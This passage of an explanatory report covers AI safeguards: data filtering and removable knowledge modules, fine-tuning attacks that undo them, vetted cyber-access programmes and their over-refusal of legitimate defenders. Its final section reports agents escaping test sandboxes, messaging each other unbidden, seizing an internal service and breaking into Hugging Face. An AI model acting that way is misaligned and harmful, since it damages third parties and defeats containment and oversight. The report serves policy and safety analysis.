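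Rathi and Radford got better results by removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. If a news story about a war contains two sentences on a disease, their classifier can remove those sentences and keep the rest. Undoing this filtering took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, an unlearning method. The largest model trained on the filtered data predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. These fractions measure how much the models failed to learn, not the effort needed to teach them later. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

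The way a developer filters training data affects how well the model can later be trained to refuse dangerous questions. A model that lacks knowledge of a subject may not recognise questions about it, so Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model that had never seen medical words refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more of the other questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

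### What developers have reported

According to Rathi and Radford, most frontier developers do at least basic data filtering. But O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the developers who had mentioned filtering gave precise details of what they had removed, how much they had removed, or how they had evaluated the result.

The most informative account is *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which covers gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The paper reports that OpenAI reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o to remove content on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and also cut several biology datasets by about half. OpenAI had not cut those datasets for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, so the two models allow a rough comparison. Once both had stopped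 refusing, they did about equally well on biology tests.

This is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, though it looks like bad news for filtering. Textbooks and papers repeat one another, so a model trained on half of them will still encounter most of the important facts. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly every relevant document and accepted the loss of many harmless ones. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, also suspect that results depend on how a developer filters, and complain that model cards rarely give enough information to compare approaches.

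Some developers have not started filtering dangerous knowledge out of their training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content from the training data of the language model Beam. It leaves detection of "individual harms" to future filtering.

### Putting dangerous knowledge in removable parts

Filtering produces a single model that lacks the filtered knowledge for every user. If a vaccine laboratory needs the missing virology, the developer has to train a second model at full cost. To avoid this, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed a training method in *Gradient Routing*. Normally, each training example adjusts weights throughout the model. In gradient routing, the developer chooses which weights each example may adjust. If documents on virology mostly adjust a reserved set of weights, the developer can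 later delete that set to remove the virology, with little loss of other knowledge.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed this into a method called GRAM, which adds a small module to each layer of the model for every restricted subject. The restricted subjects in their main experiment were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for proprietary code. Training on a virology document always updates the virology modules, but updates the shared weights only half the time. During training on general text, a random module is occasionally switched on so that the shared weights learn to work with or without it. After training, the developer can switch each module on or off for each customer.

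In models of up to 5 billion parameters, GRAM came close to the results of filtering. It produced five versions of the model in one training run, whereas filtering would have needed five runs. GRAM also worked better when labels were missing, which is a serious problem in practice because nobody can label a whole training collection correctly. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the data, the GRAM model without its modules predicted restricted text as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training. The filtered model did as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85%. They think this may be because once a module has specialised in virology, unlabelled virology documents mostly change that module too.

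Even 60% is far from ignorance, although much of it probably reflects general language skill. Roland and colleagues tested resistance to fine-tuning with only about half a million tokens. They do not know whether the separation survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they warn that frontier developers may find the method too complex. Anthropic researchers worked on both this study and the one by Shilov and colleagues, so the company evidently takes the idea seriously, but neither study describes using it in a commercial model.

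Both of those studies build the separation in from the start. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, instead describes REX, a method for finished models. It applies to "mixture of experts" models, in which many small sub-networks share the work and only a few process each token. REX adds eight new experts to each mixture-of-experts layer, copied from the existing experts used most for dangerous text. Further training then puts dangerous material into the new experts, while general text maintains only the old ones. Finally, the developer deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to what remains.

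The table gives scores on WMDP-Bio for three open-weight models before and after 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning. A lower score means the model has less of the dangerous knowledge, and random guessing scores about 25%.

| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| RMU, before fine-tuning | 44.1% | 37.4% | 29.2% |
| RMU, after fine-tuning | 78.3% | 82.0% | 60.8% |
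| REX, before fine-tuning | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| REX, after fine-tuning with the new experts attached, then deleted | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| REX, after fine-tuning with the new experts already deleted | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |

The results for RMU show that a low score straight after unlearning is weak evidence that the unlearning will last. Jin and colleagues removed the life sciences from the fine-tuning data, but the model still regained most of the biology it had lost.

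REX did better, but its headline result, 42.8% for Qwen3.5, applies when the developer does the fine-tuning. The new experts are attached during this fine-tuning, so much of the relearned biology goes into parts that the developer then deletes. Someone who downloads the public version does not have those experts, so the 63% in the bottom row better indicates what would happen after release. Someone who deliberately trained the model on dangerous biology would presumably recover even more, which the main experiments did not test. REX seems most useful to a developer that wants to sell a full version to approved customers and publish a restricted one.

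### What filtering cannot separate

All these methods damage models' knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Removing biology with REX lowered the three models' scores on a general knowledge test by four to six points. Ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the decrease. Better engineering might reduce this damage, but not where medicine and weapons depend on the same facts.

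Filters also misclassify documents. Shilov and colleagues report that the Deep Ignorance classifier caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A developer that adjusts a filter to remove fewer harmless documents will miss more dangerous ones, and a model may not need many to learn what they contain. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from scraps of it in English documents. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may notice a bad filter only at the end of a long training run, and might then have to start again.

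Even a perfect filter might not be enough, because a model can combine harmless facts into harmful knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that applies optimisation techniques to general chemistry and arrives at a harmful synthesis. If models did this easily, larger ones should recover more of what the filter removed. Two studies, one by Rathi and Radford and the other by Roland and colleagues, instead found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. That is encouraging, but their largest models had 1.8 and 5 billion parameters respectively, and neither study tested a model that reasons at length before answering. Casper and colleagues still list the problem as open.

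Filtering works much less well for simple tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, in which models trained without toxic and otherwise harmful text were sometimes easier to attack after safety training than unfiltered models. They suggest that filtering works better when its target can be removed precisely. A technical fact about a virus appears in a small share of documents, and a model that has not read them is unlikely to produce it. But a model can form an insult from ordinary words, and seeing many insults may make it better at recognising and avoiding them. If this is right, filtering is unlikely to do much about manipulation or loss of control, which depend more on a model's tendencies and general skills than on rare facts.

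Cyberattacks fall somewhere in between. REX lowered Qwen3.5's score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous security knowledge from 57.6% to 28.2%, close to chance. But a model can do badly on such a test and still be good at finding flaws in unfamiliar code. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without weakening cyber defence.

Filtering also faces a political objection. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that whoever can remove virology from a model can remove history in the same way. They cite reports that Chinese AI companies filter out material that conflicts with official ideology. Censored text can affect foreign models too, and some Western models give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese. The objection strengthens the case for developers to publish the categories they remove, though it does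 not show that filtering out weapons-related material is wrong. Developers could publish the categories without releasing the documents.

### Open-weight models and the gpt-oss test

Data filtering matters most for open-weight models, because developers cannot enforce filters, monitoring or account bans on people who run the model themselves. Casper and colleagues point out that developers also cannot recall these models. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do that with gpt-oss-120b, the larger version of gpt-oss, which people download more than three million times a month. Users have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. But open weights also let independent researchers study models closely and keep control of AI from concentrating in a few companies, which is why Casper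 and colleagues want better safeguards for open models.

Developers had often assessed open models by counting how many harmful requests they refused. Refusal counts are a poor measure of the risk from a model that anyone can retrain, so OpenAI retrained gpt-oss for harmful uses before releasing it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but unable to train such a model from scratch. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b until it almost never refused. They then made it as capable as they could in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity.

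In biology, the retrained model scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on every internal test except one, where it scored a point higher. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On tests by SecureBio, the retrained model roughly matched o3 on average and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. The retrained model did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 got through any of the simulated networks without hints.

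OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

This was a much better test than counting refusals, and other developers of open models should copy it. It gives an estimate of the worst case but not a firm upper limit. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited training data and used fairly simple tools. They also did not give the model the documents that OpenAI had filtered out, an obvious step for a well-funded attacker.

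OpenAI also argued that releasing gpt-oss added little danger because, on most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near its level. Every developer can make this argument in turn, so a series of small steps could take open models past a dangerous threshold without any single release appearing responsible. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and say that developers should also consider absolute risk.

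The reassurance is also dated. By July 2025, OpenAI was treating its ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. If that lag held, open models would have reached a similar level by about July 2026.

### Tamper resistance in 2026

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a model's safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning. Some methods simulate this during training and adjust the weights so that the fine-tuning works badly. These methods have a poor record. O'Brien and colleagues left out a well-known one, TAR, partly because earlier tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and considerably damaged the model's other abilities.

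*TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis" in evaluation: researchers choose different attacks, assume different attackers and measure success differently, so it is hard to say which method is best. The benchmark tests 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against the same nine kinds of tampering. Shared tests like these should at least make it harder for a method to look good because it faced only weak attacks.

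Casper and colleagues, writing in August 2026, hold that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model. The realistic aim is to make this harder. Deep Ignorance raised the effort required more than tenfold over earlier methods, but the longest attack in the paper still used only 34 processor-hours, a negligible part of the budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed. A larger model would take more computing to retrain, but present methods are still more likely to deter a novice with a laptop than a well-funded group. Because nobody can undo a release, Casper and colleagues recommend that developers offer partial access first and watch for unexpected uses before they publish the weights.

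A developer's precautions cover only its own model, and companies and attackers can choose among many. The open models that Wallace and colleagues used for comparison, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, all come from China. American firms build on such models too. The search company Perplexity, for example, released an altered version of DeepSeek R1 and appears to have used R1 in its research tool. Such a firm can add filters to its product, but it cannot change what the model learned in its original training and may be unable to find out what the developer removed. If a comparable model trained on unfiltered data is free to download, an attacker has little reason to spend money restoring knowledge to a filtered one. Filtering by one company will therefore do little to reduce the danger from open models unless the developers of similarly capable models do it too.

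## Restricting cyber capabilities to vetted users

People who defend computer systems and people who attack them start with the same work. Both look for vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in software that let an outsider do things the owner never intended. Defenders often then write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a vulnerability, to prove that it is real and learn how serious it is. A model that helps with these steps has already done the difficult part by the time the defender writes a patch to repair the software or the attacker uses the exploit to break in.

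OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a user's request for a tool that gets past the prompts protecting stored passwords on a Mac and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies. A company's security testers might want this tool to find out what malware could take from an employee's laptop, but a criminal might want it to break into that employee's accounts. OpenAI's general model GPT-5.6 Sol refused the request, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for approved security researchers, fulfilled it.

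Even a published patch can help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview can turn newly disclosed vulnerabilities into working exploits in hours instead of weeks. An organisation that takes a month to install a patch could be exposed for nearly all of that month.

Filters against biological weapons also block some legitimate work, but fairly few people need help with dangerous pathogens. Writing exploits is ordinary work in the security industry, and almost every programmer sometimes has to look for security flaws, so a strict cyber filter obstructs many more people. By August 2026, many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

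Trusted access means giving verified users capabilities that a developer blocks for everyone else. It depends on Know Your Customer (KYC) checks, a term from banking, which cover who a customer is, who controls the account and whether its use fits the stated purpose. Developers can combine trusted access with a staged release, in which a small group gets the model first and larger groups follow. Anthropic and OpenAI did both in 2026, but Anthropic began with far fewer users.

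### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic (2026) announced Mythos Preview in April but did not release it to the public. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic instead gave defenders access through Project Glasswing, whose founding members included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Fortune (2026) reported that roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

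In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company looked for organisations where a successful attack on their code would be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members came from industries such as power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also had access.

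A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and offered Glasswing members an upgrade to Claude Mythos 5. Fable passes risky cyber requests to a weaker model, as it does with risky biology requests. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would also go to the weaker model. Organisations working in cybersecurity can now apply for access to Mythos, as biomedical research organisations can.

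Anthropic also offers some of Mythos's capabilities without giving users direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is highest when a user can prompt a model directly and try to steer it. From August, large business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security, which returns a list of vulnerabilities with suggested patches. Customers can't ask Mythos to write an exploit. Anthropic is also helping security companies build Mythos into their own products in this way.

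This arrangement is probably much safer than direct access, but the output is still useful to an attacker. A vulnerability report shows where the flaw is, and an attacker who has it could ask another model to write the exploit. Claude Security is for code that the customer owns, but much commercial software contains open-source code that thousands of other companies also use.

### Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

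OpenAI admitted more people from the start. In April, when about 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview, OpenAI was adding levels to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, as Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported. Users who passed stricter checks got more powerful tools. In August, OpenAI introduced two levels called Daybreak Blue, for most defenders, and Daybreak Red, for those whose work includes writing exploits or attacking systems with permission.

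OpenAI measured how much each access level unlocks by giving its models requests for advanced offensive work, such as bypassing a login or combining several vulnerabilities into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Daybreak Blue removed the filters around the model, but the model still refused almost everything because of its training. OpenAI therefore trained another version of the model to remove those refusals.

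GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. In expert tests, Astra built an attack that broke out of a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

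OpenAI nevertheless released Astra widely on September 3, after strengthening its safeguards. The public version could review code for security problems but would not create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. In tests with cyber jailbreaks, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers around the model have to catch the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra refuses a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

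OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions would also prevent some legitimate defensive work, as Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The company gave the advanced functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them through Daybreak Blue, but so far it has done so only in part. According to OpenAI's Daybreak help page, Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra only if their organisation also has Red approval, and for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra they need Red itself.

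GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra with extra security training, followed on November 5. OpenAI rates it Critical too. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that only a small number of approved customers would have it at first. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), OpenAI's results show that the model wrote working exploits for 948 of the 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities it reproduced, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 166. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into exploits. Android Central gives a score of 42.4% for Astra. If the scores are comparable, much of the danger is already in Astra, the general model, and the public is relying more on Astra's safeguards than on the restrictions on GPT-6 Cyber.

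The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the Astra models with those cyber safeguards switched off. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, whose designers had reviewed its security and had not planted any way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts with no human help, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

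### How users qualify and what the companies record

By late 2026, both companies were taking applications instead of relying mainly on invitations. The table shows the levels that each offers.

| Level | Who can apply | What the company checks | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity and a description of the security work | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities |
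| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Also evidence of professional security testing | Writing exploits and attacking systems with the owner's permission |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Also authority to test critical systems, in a review with the US government | Testing power grids, flight systems and similar targets |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults | Identity, security work and intended use | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and some other general models |
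| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | As for Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals from the Astra models, and use of GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Organisations with Daybreak Red | Separate approval and a verified security setup | Use of GPT-6 Cyber |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out its checks in unusual detail. Individuals must show a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must give their legal name, address and registration number. To get Red Team Access, a company's own testing team must show that the company has a real security programme, for example with a recognised certificate or a bug bounty scheme that has run for at least a year. The team must also provide evidence such as professional qualifications, published research or a redacted test report. A small testing firm can qualify with a business registration at least a year old,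 two certified testers and a recent client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

These checks make it reasonably clear that an applicant does security work, which is much better than guessing from the text of a request. They are less useful for judging a particular attack. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the target approves every test in advance. However, the model can't verify that the owner of a given server has agreed, so a real tester could still attack a target without permission.

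OpenAI publishes less about its standards. It considers the risks and the applicant's identity, intended use and "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion is vague. Buying other OpenAI products does not guarantee approval.

Approved users still face limits. Anthropic forbids extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage and some other activities at every level, and keeps its biology filters on. Both companies require separate arrangements before a security firm can use the models for its customers. Anthropic normally allows this only if the customers never prompt the model or see its raw output.

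Anthropic normally requires approved users to let it retain their data so that it can monitor what they do, although it makes exceptions for some organisations with an existing exemption. OpenAI monitors Daybreak accounts and by default does not delete their data immediately. GPT-6 Cyber customers whose data OpenAI does not retain must instead set up a system called Private Safety Processing. Retained conversations can help a company detect misuse and investigate attacks, but many defenders have good reasons not to want a detailed record of their weaknesses on another company's servers. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage that they control.

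Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. If a customer exceeds the limit of 75 or 25 users on Anthropic's developer platform, the software automatically cuts off access for all the customer's teams until the number falls. OpenAI makes its models stricter for accounts it considers risky. Its help page lists forbidden uses, such as reselling access, but gives no procedure for removing someone or appealing a removal.

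Governments can also cut off access. In June, US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. After the government lifted the controls, Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A hospital abroad that depended on such a model for security could therefore lose access without having done anything wrong.

### What early access achieved

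Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May, a few weeks into the project, about 50 members had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, a weaker model. This suggests that Mythos Preview made a real difference, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

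Anthropic separately used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly at independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real vulnerabilities, but agreed with the severity rating for only 1,094 (62.4%). If the 62.4% rate holds for all 6,202, the scan found nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities.

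Fixing them went much more slowly. Anthropic had told the projects' maintainers about an estimated 530 serious vulnerabilities, and the maintainers had patched 75. Anthropic had confirmed another 827 but not yet disclosed them. The count of patches was taken early in the usual 90-day period between telling maintainers and telling the public, and it probably missed some. But a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

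Companies repairing their own code did better. In three weeks, Claude Security customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. They could apply fixes without having to persuade outside maintainers to accept them. This comparison suggests that restricted access matters less than staff and money for repairs, at least while less capable models can still find many flaws. Anthropic seems to have reached a similar conclusion. After giving $4 million to open-source security organisations through Glasswing, it announced a further $35 million in credits for its models in August, partly to pay for patching.

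### Stolen accounts and dishonest users

The obvious way around a vetted-access programme is to use an approved user's account. A few unauthorised people reportedly got access to Mythos Preview while Anthropic was limiting it to selected organisations. A criminal might steal a password, bribe an employee, or break into a small security firm and use the model from there.

Anthropic and OpenAI have sensible defences against theft. Anthropic's higher levels require phishing-resistant logins, devices that the organisation controls and background checks on staff. From December 15, it will stop Defense Access users from relying on long-lived access keys, which work for anyone who copies them. OpenAI has required physical security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September and accepts GPT-6 Cyber requests only from internet addresses on an approved list. However, organisations themselves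 attest that they meet many of Anthropic's requirements, so a careless customer could claim better security than it has.

Dishonest insiders are harder to stop, and their number grows as the programme expands. Suppose 200 organisations each give access to 75 people, and each person has a one in 10,000 chance per year of misusing the access or letting someone else use it. The chance of at least one case in a year is about 78%. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need advanced cyber tools. With that many users, the company would have to assume that some are hostile and rely on detecting misuse.

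Trusted access is still worth having in these circumstances. An attacker has to pass an identity check or compromise a user who has passed one, then work on a system where the developer may keep records and can close the account. Most criminals would probably look for an easier tool. These obstacles might not deter an intelligence service, particularly if it needed the model for only a few hours.

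OpenAI warns that reducing a model's safeguards increases the risk from the model's own actions as well as from users' requests, so some danger remains even when every user is honest. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems while OpenAI's normal production safeguards were off for testing. OpenAI therefore advises Daybreak customers to isolate the models from the open internet and sensitive systems, and says it trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits researchers set.

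### Defenders who cannot get access

Large organisations got Mythos Preview months before everyone else, partly by design. If only 200 organisations can have a model, a company whose code runs on a billion devices is a better choice than a village clinic. The clinic may still benefit, because a patch to Firefox protects everyone who installs it, but no patch from Mozilla will fix the clinic's own badly configured network.

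The newer programmes are more open. An independent researcher with a paid Claude account can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Small organisations without security staff can use products that run Mythos in the background or hire a firm that uses it, which is more useful to most of them than permission to write exploits.

Small testing firms have more reason to complain, because they compete with companies that can already write exploits with a frontier model and may struggle to produce the necessary certificates and client references. Individuals can't apply for Red Team Access, however skilled they are. Reviews for that level were taking longer than the planned two weeks because of high demand.

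The same requirements are probably harder to meet in poorer countries, where fewer firms have internationally recognised certificates or can afford the models. Glasswing's expansion covered "more than 15 countries", but most countries still had no member. Anthropic says it wants to extend the programme much further. It could also accept local evidence of competence, or ask national cybersecurity agencies to recommend defenders, though some governments would probably recommend hackers who work for them.

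When Glasswing expanded in June, The Next Web noted that academic researchers lacked the access they needed to examine Mythos independently. The AI Security Institute and some security companies had tested it, but a few chosen testers are a poor substitute for the wider research community.

### Companies as judges of trust

Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI the new "kingmakers" of cybersecurity in June, after organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. Now an AI company can give one firm a large advantage over another by approving its application first. Axios also pointed out that selective access lets the developers sell powerful models without releasing them to the public, which gives them a commercial reason to favour it.

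Developers are well placed to decide who gets access because they know their models best. Anthropic's published criteria are a clear improvement on private lobbying, because a rejected firm can see what it lacks and apply again after a week. But Anthropic still writes the rules, judges the applications and hears the complaints. Involving the US government in the most sensitive decisions adds some public authority, but it might not reassure a foreign applicant such as a European power company.

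In December, Microsoft proposed a larger role for governments, which would expand KYC requirements across the AI supply chain. Companies selling large amounts of computing power and companies selling access to models would both have to check their customers. They would try to find out who is buying, who ultimately controls the access, and whether later activity suggests a stolen account, an attempt to evade the rules or serious misuse. Countries would agree on a minimum standard for checks, monitoring and record-keeping, and on which warning signs should trigger a closer look.

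The best reason to do this is that a criminal whom OpenAI turns away can try another company or country. Checks on computing power might also catch someone who plans to run a large open-weight model, but they would do little to stop an attacker from running a small model on equipment they already own. Microsoft sells computing power and belongs to Glasswing, so it has an interest in how governments write such rules, and expensive requirements could burden its smaller competitors more than Microsoft. Still, a common standard would leave less to each developer's judgement, and companies that share warnings could detect an attacker who looks harmless to each of them separately.

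Outsiders also need to know whether the vetting works. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, found that evaluations had concentrated on the standard public versions of models. They had covered trusted-access programmes less consistently, even though these programmes can change the risk considerably. The finding concerns biology, but cyber programmes have a similar gap. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6-Cyber before launch but gave customers access before publishing the full safety documentation. It did publish a system card with its *GPT‑6 Cyber* announcement.

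Much of the protection comes from deciding who can use the model, so developers need to test that process as well as the model itself. In their descriptions of their programmes, Anthropic and OpenAI do not say how many applicants they reject, how many accounts they close or how quickly they notice a stolen one. A developer could hire people to apply on behalf of a fake security firm, or to take over an approved account with the owner's consent and see how long they can misuse it. Such tests would cost little compared with training a model, and would show whether developers are right to rely on their identity checks.

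### How long the head start lasts

Staged release gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have a similar model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI released Astra five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but restricted Astra's cyber functions. If open-weight models lag by as much as Casper and colleagues cite, attackers could get an unrestricted model as good as Mythos Preview between October 2026 and April 2027.

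A few months can be enough for a company like Mozilla, which can repair its browser and send the new version to users. The time is much less useful to a water company running old equipment that it can't easily update. The value of the head start therefore depends on how quickly people repair software and install the repairs. By late May, maintainers had patched only 75 of 530 serious vulnerabilities.

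Defenders also have to repeat the search with each new model. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities with the help of Mythos Preview in the spring, but in November GPT-6 Cyber found another 81 in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity. Some may have been in new code. An intensive search by one of the best models then available had missed the rest, so even a defender who made good use of early access to Mythos Preview in April still needed early access to GPT-6 Cyber in November.

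## Containing models during training after the Hugging Face incident

Vetting customers does not reduce the risk from a model that has not yet been released. In July 2026, during one of OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests, models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers called this the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long worried about.

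Containment should have prevented the incident. It places technical limits on what a model can reach during training or testing, such as the internet or the company's other systems. Since July, OpenAI has rebuilt its containment and added monitoring, emergency stopping and written safety arguments.

### What happened between May and July

The test was ExploitGym, which OpenAI later also used to measure how well GPT-6 Cyber writes exploits. OpenAI ran it with many agents, copies of a model that each work through a task with tools such as a command line. Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct internet access and was supposed to work alone. Most of the harmful activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The prototype was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was responsible for less of the activity.

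The isolation failed, and agents reached the internet, OpenAI's internal systems and Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-May | Agents in training began leaving messages for one another, which OpenAI had not enabled |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this |
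| June 27 | A security alert led on-call staff to ExploitGym, but they advised that the test need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Agents caused an outage, and OpenAI found that they had taken over an internal service |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests after repairs |
| July 8 | Agents got back onto the internet |
| July 10–13 | Agents found Hugging Face passwords and keys online and broke into its systems |
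| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked |
| July 19–20 | Another alert led OpenAI to stop the test and connect it with the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. One agent copied a small part of a private dataset into a public one. At OpenAI, agents gained administrator control of a research computing cluster, though OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

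Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police before it knew who was behind it. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 logged events with GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. It ran the model on its own hardware so that the stolen credentials in the logs stayed inside the company. It had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace its credentials, but it found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets. The immediate harm was therefore limited, though Booth notes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

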